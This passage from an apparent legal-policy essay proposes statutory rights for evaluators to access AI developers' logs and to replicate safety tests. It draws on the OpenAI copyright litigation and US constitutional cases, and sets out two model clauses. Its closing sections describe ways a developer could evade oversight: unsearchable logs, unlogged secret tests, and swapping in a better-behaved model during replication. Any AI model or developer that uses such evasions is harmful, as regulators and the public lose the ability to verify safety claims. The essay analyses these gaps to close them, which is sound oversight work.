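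In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and put off a decision on penalties (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). The news organizations filed a new motion for sanctions in July. OpenAI opposed it in August, denying that it had violated an order to preserve logs or misled anyone about its ability to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of November 11, Stein had not decided the main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

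A statute has to set safeguards for personal data in advance, unlike a court, which can supervise each exchange between two parties. The DSA rules offer one model for Europe by making the platform's duty to give access its legal basis for sharing personal data. An AI statute should also have a neutral body remove personal details from the logs, since a developer could remove too much.

### Trade secrets

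Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency test data containing trade secrets to get its pesticides registered. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that these trade secrets were property, so if the agency revealed them, that could be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation.

The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of data marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. From late 1978, the law specified what the agency could use and disclose, so Monsanto could no longer reasonably expect secrecy. An AI statute should therefore state from the outset who may see the logs and what they may publish. Applying the statute to logs written before it passed will be harder to defend against a takings claim.

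Monsanto also got a license to sell pesticides in return, whereas developers need no license to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for a grower's property, and a developer would make the same argument about selling AI. Letting an evaluator read logs under a duty of secrecy is much safer than publishing them, because the secret keeps most of its value. Similarly, under the DSA rules, commercial concerns are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not an automatic reason to refuse access.

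### Inspection without prior review

Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement by five votes to four because a business must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being penalized for refusing. The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. An AI developer probably wouldn't qualify today.

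A law granting access to logs can work within this ruling, because the review can be quick and the police in *Patel* didn't need to suspect a crime to demand the register. But a developer could alter its logs while the judge considers the request. For hotels, the Court said that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing, and log checkpoints serve the same purpose for AI developers' logs.

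Physical entry raises a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter it. The Court distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections, so a right of entry would be easier to defend for government inspectors than for private researchers. Remote access to a secure environment avoids most of the problem.

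### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what the US government can make a company say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can often require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Opinions get more protection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The court applied the First Amendment even though the reports would go to the state, not the public.

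Logs already exist, so a developer can hand them over without giving an opinion. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge. A law is therefore safer if it requires developers to report a result, such as "the model solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges", than if it requires them to rate the risk. This gives drafters another reason to prefer precise claims.

### Statute, audit market or voluntary commitments

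Supporters of a statutory right argue that the developers outsiders most need to examine are the least likely to invite them in. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigators show that even a cooperative company can exclude the most awkward weeks from an investigation. The main drawback of a statute is its rigidity. A legislature that listed the required records in 2024 would probably have left out messages between agents.

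Brundage and colleagues prefer a private market of auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments alone have enough technical skill and agility. They would create demand for audits through government purchasing and insurance. Some of them work for METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which assess or certify AI, so they have an interest in the outcome.

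Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess a company or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit if stricter entry rules kept out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. The argument is still right, because a developer choosing between a strict auditor and a lenient one at half the price needs a reason to choose the strict one.

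The case for starting with voluntary commitments is that nobody yet knows which records matter most, and trial audits are a cheap way to find out. Outsiders have so far gained the deepest access through contracts. But a voluntary system produces the least evidence about companies that don't join, and any company that does can leave when an audit goes badly.

The three approaches can be combined. A statute should cover what an unwilling developer would never agree to: continuous logging, preservation, entry after an incident, and publication that the developer cannot veto. Test methods change too fast for legislation, so auditors can develop them under supervision, and they can be tried first in voluntary pilots.

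### Two model clauses

The first clause covers access to logs.

A law granting access to logs could require a developer to log every training run, evaluation and internal use of a covered model, and to send the regulator a log checkpoint every hour. Whoever supplies the computing power would separately report each job to the regulator. The developer would have to keep the logs for five years, in a form that an evaluator can search with the same tools as the developer's own staff. Within five working days of a release, a listed incident or a request from the regulator, the developer would have to let an approved evaluator read every log that the evaluator decides is relevant to a safety claim or the incident. A body appointed by the regulator would first remove personal data. The developer could ask a judge to narrow the request before it faces a penalty for refusing, and the judge would have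 to decide within ten days. The evaluator could publish its findings without the developer's approval, but the regulator could remove dangerous methods, security details and trade secrets, and would have to publish its reason for each removal. A safety claim would count as unsupported if a log needed to check it is missing, unreadable or false.

The second covers replication.

> While a developer relies on a safety claim, and for two years afterwards, it must keep the checkpoint it tested, the transcripts and everything else needed to repeat the test, including the list of excluded runs. It must give the regulator a hash of the checkpoint when it publishes the claim. On request, the developer must pay for an approved evaluator to rescore the transcripts, rerun the test with the original limits on attempts and tokens, and try altered versions of the tasks. Before any rerun, the developer and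 the evaluator must file the number of runs, the scoring rules and the difference that would count as a conflict. The regulator must settle any disagreements. The developer must do as many new runs as the evaluator. The evaluator must publish both results, subject to the limits in the access clause.

### A developer that complies in form only

Drafters can test the clauses against the conduct alleged in the copyright case, whether or not the allegations are true. In their brief for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. They also allege that it kept deleting logs after a judge ordered it to stop, and had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample as a result. For months they asked for a set of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had already stripped of personal details. In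 May 2026, they write, OpenAI told them that the set had been available for over a year on a machine it had given them for inspecting training data. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*.

| The developer's move | What the clauses do |
|---|---|
| Keeps every log, but in compressed files that nobody can search | It breaks the rule on equal search tools, and its claims count as unsupported |
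| Hides the key dataset among thousands of others | The evaluator can find it with the staff's own tools, if the staff can |
| Blacks out nearly everything in the name of privacy | It can't, because a neutral body removes personal data |
| Challenges every request in court | It gains ten days each time, while the log checkpoints keep arriving |
| Proposes that only a 20-point difference should count as a conflict | The regulator sets the figure |
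| Publishes only vague claims | It largely escapes the replication clause, but a release or incident still opens the logs of any claim it makes |

Developers would be most tempted by the last move, because a developer that promises nothing precise has little to preserve or repeat. To close this gap, the drafter should define safety claims to include the risk summaries that California already requires from large developers. Vague summaries would still be hard to contradict, but the evaluator could read the tests behind them.

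Developers could evade the access clause in two other ways. Staff could discuss an alarming result by phone and write nothing down, which only interviews would reveal. A developer that owns its data centers could also run a secret test and leave it out of both the log and the report of computing jobs, because it writes both. Meters that the regulator installs and reads would make such a test harder to hide, at considerable cost.

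The replication clause has a similar weakness. A developer could register the hash of the right checkpoint and then use a better-behaved model to answer the evaluator's questions. An evaluator who only sends requests to the developer's servers can't detect the substitution. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to load the weights onto a machine that the developer doesn't control, check their hash and run the test there. Developers guard their weights more closely than almost anything else, so they would probably resist this requirement the most.
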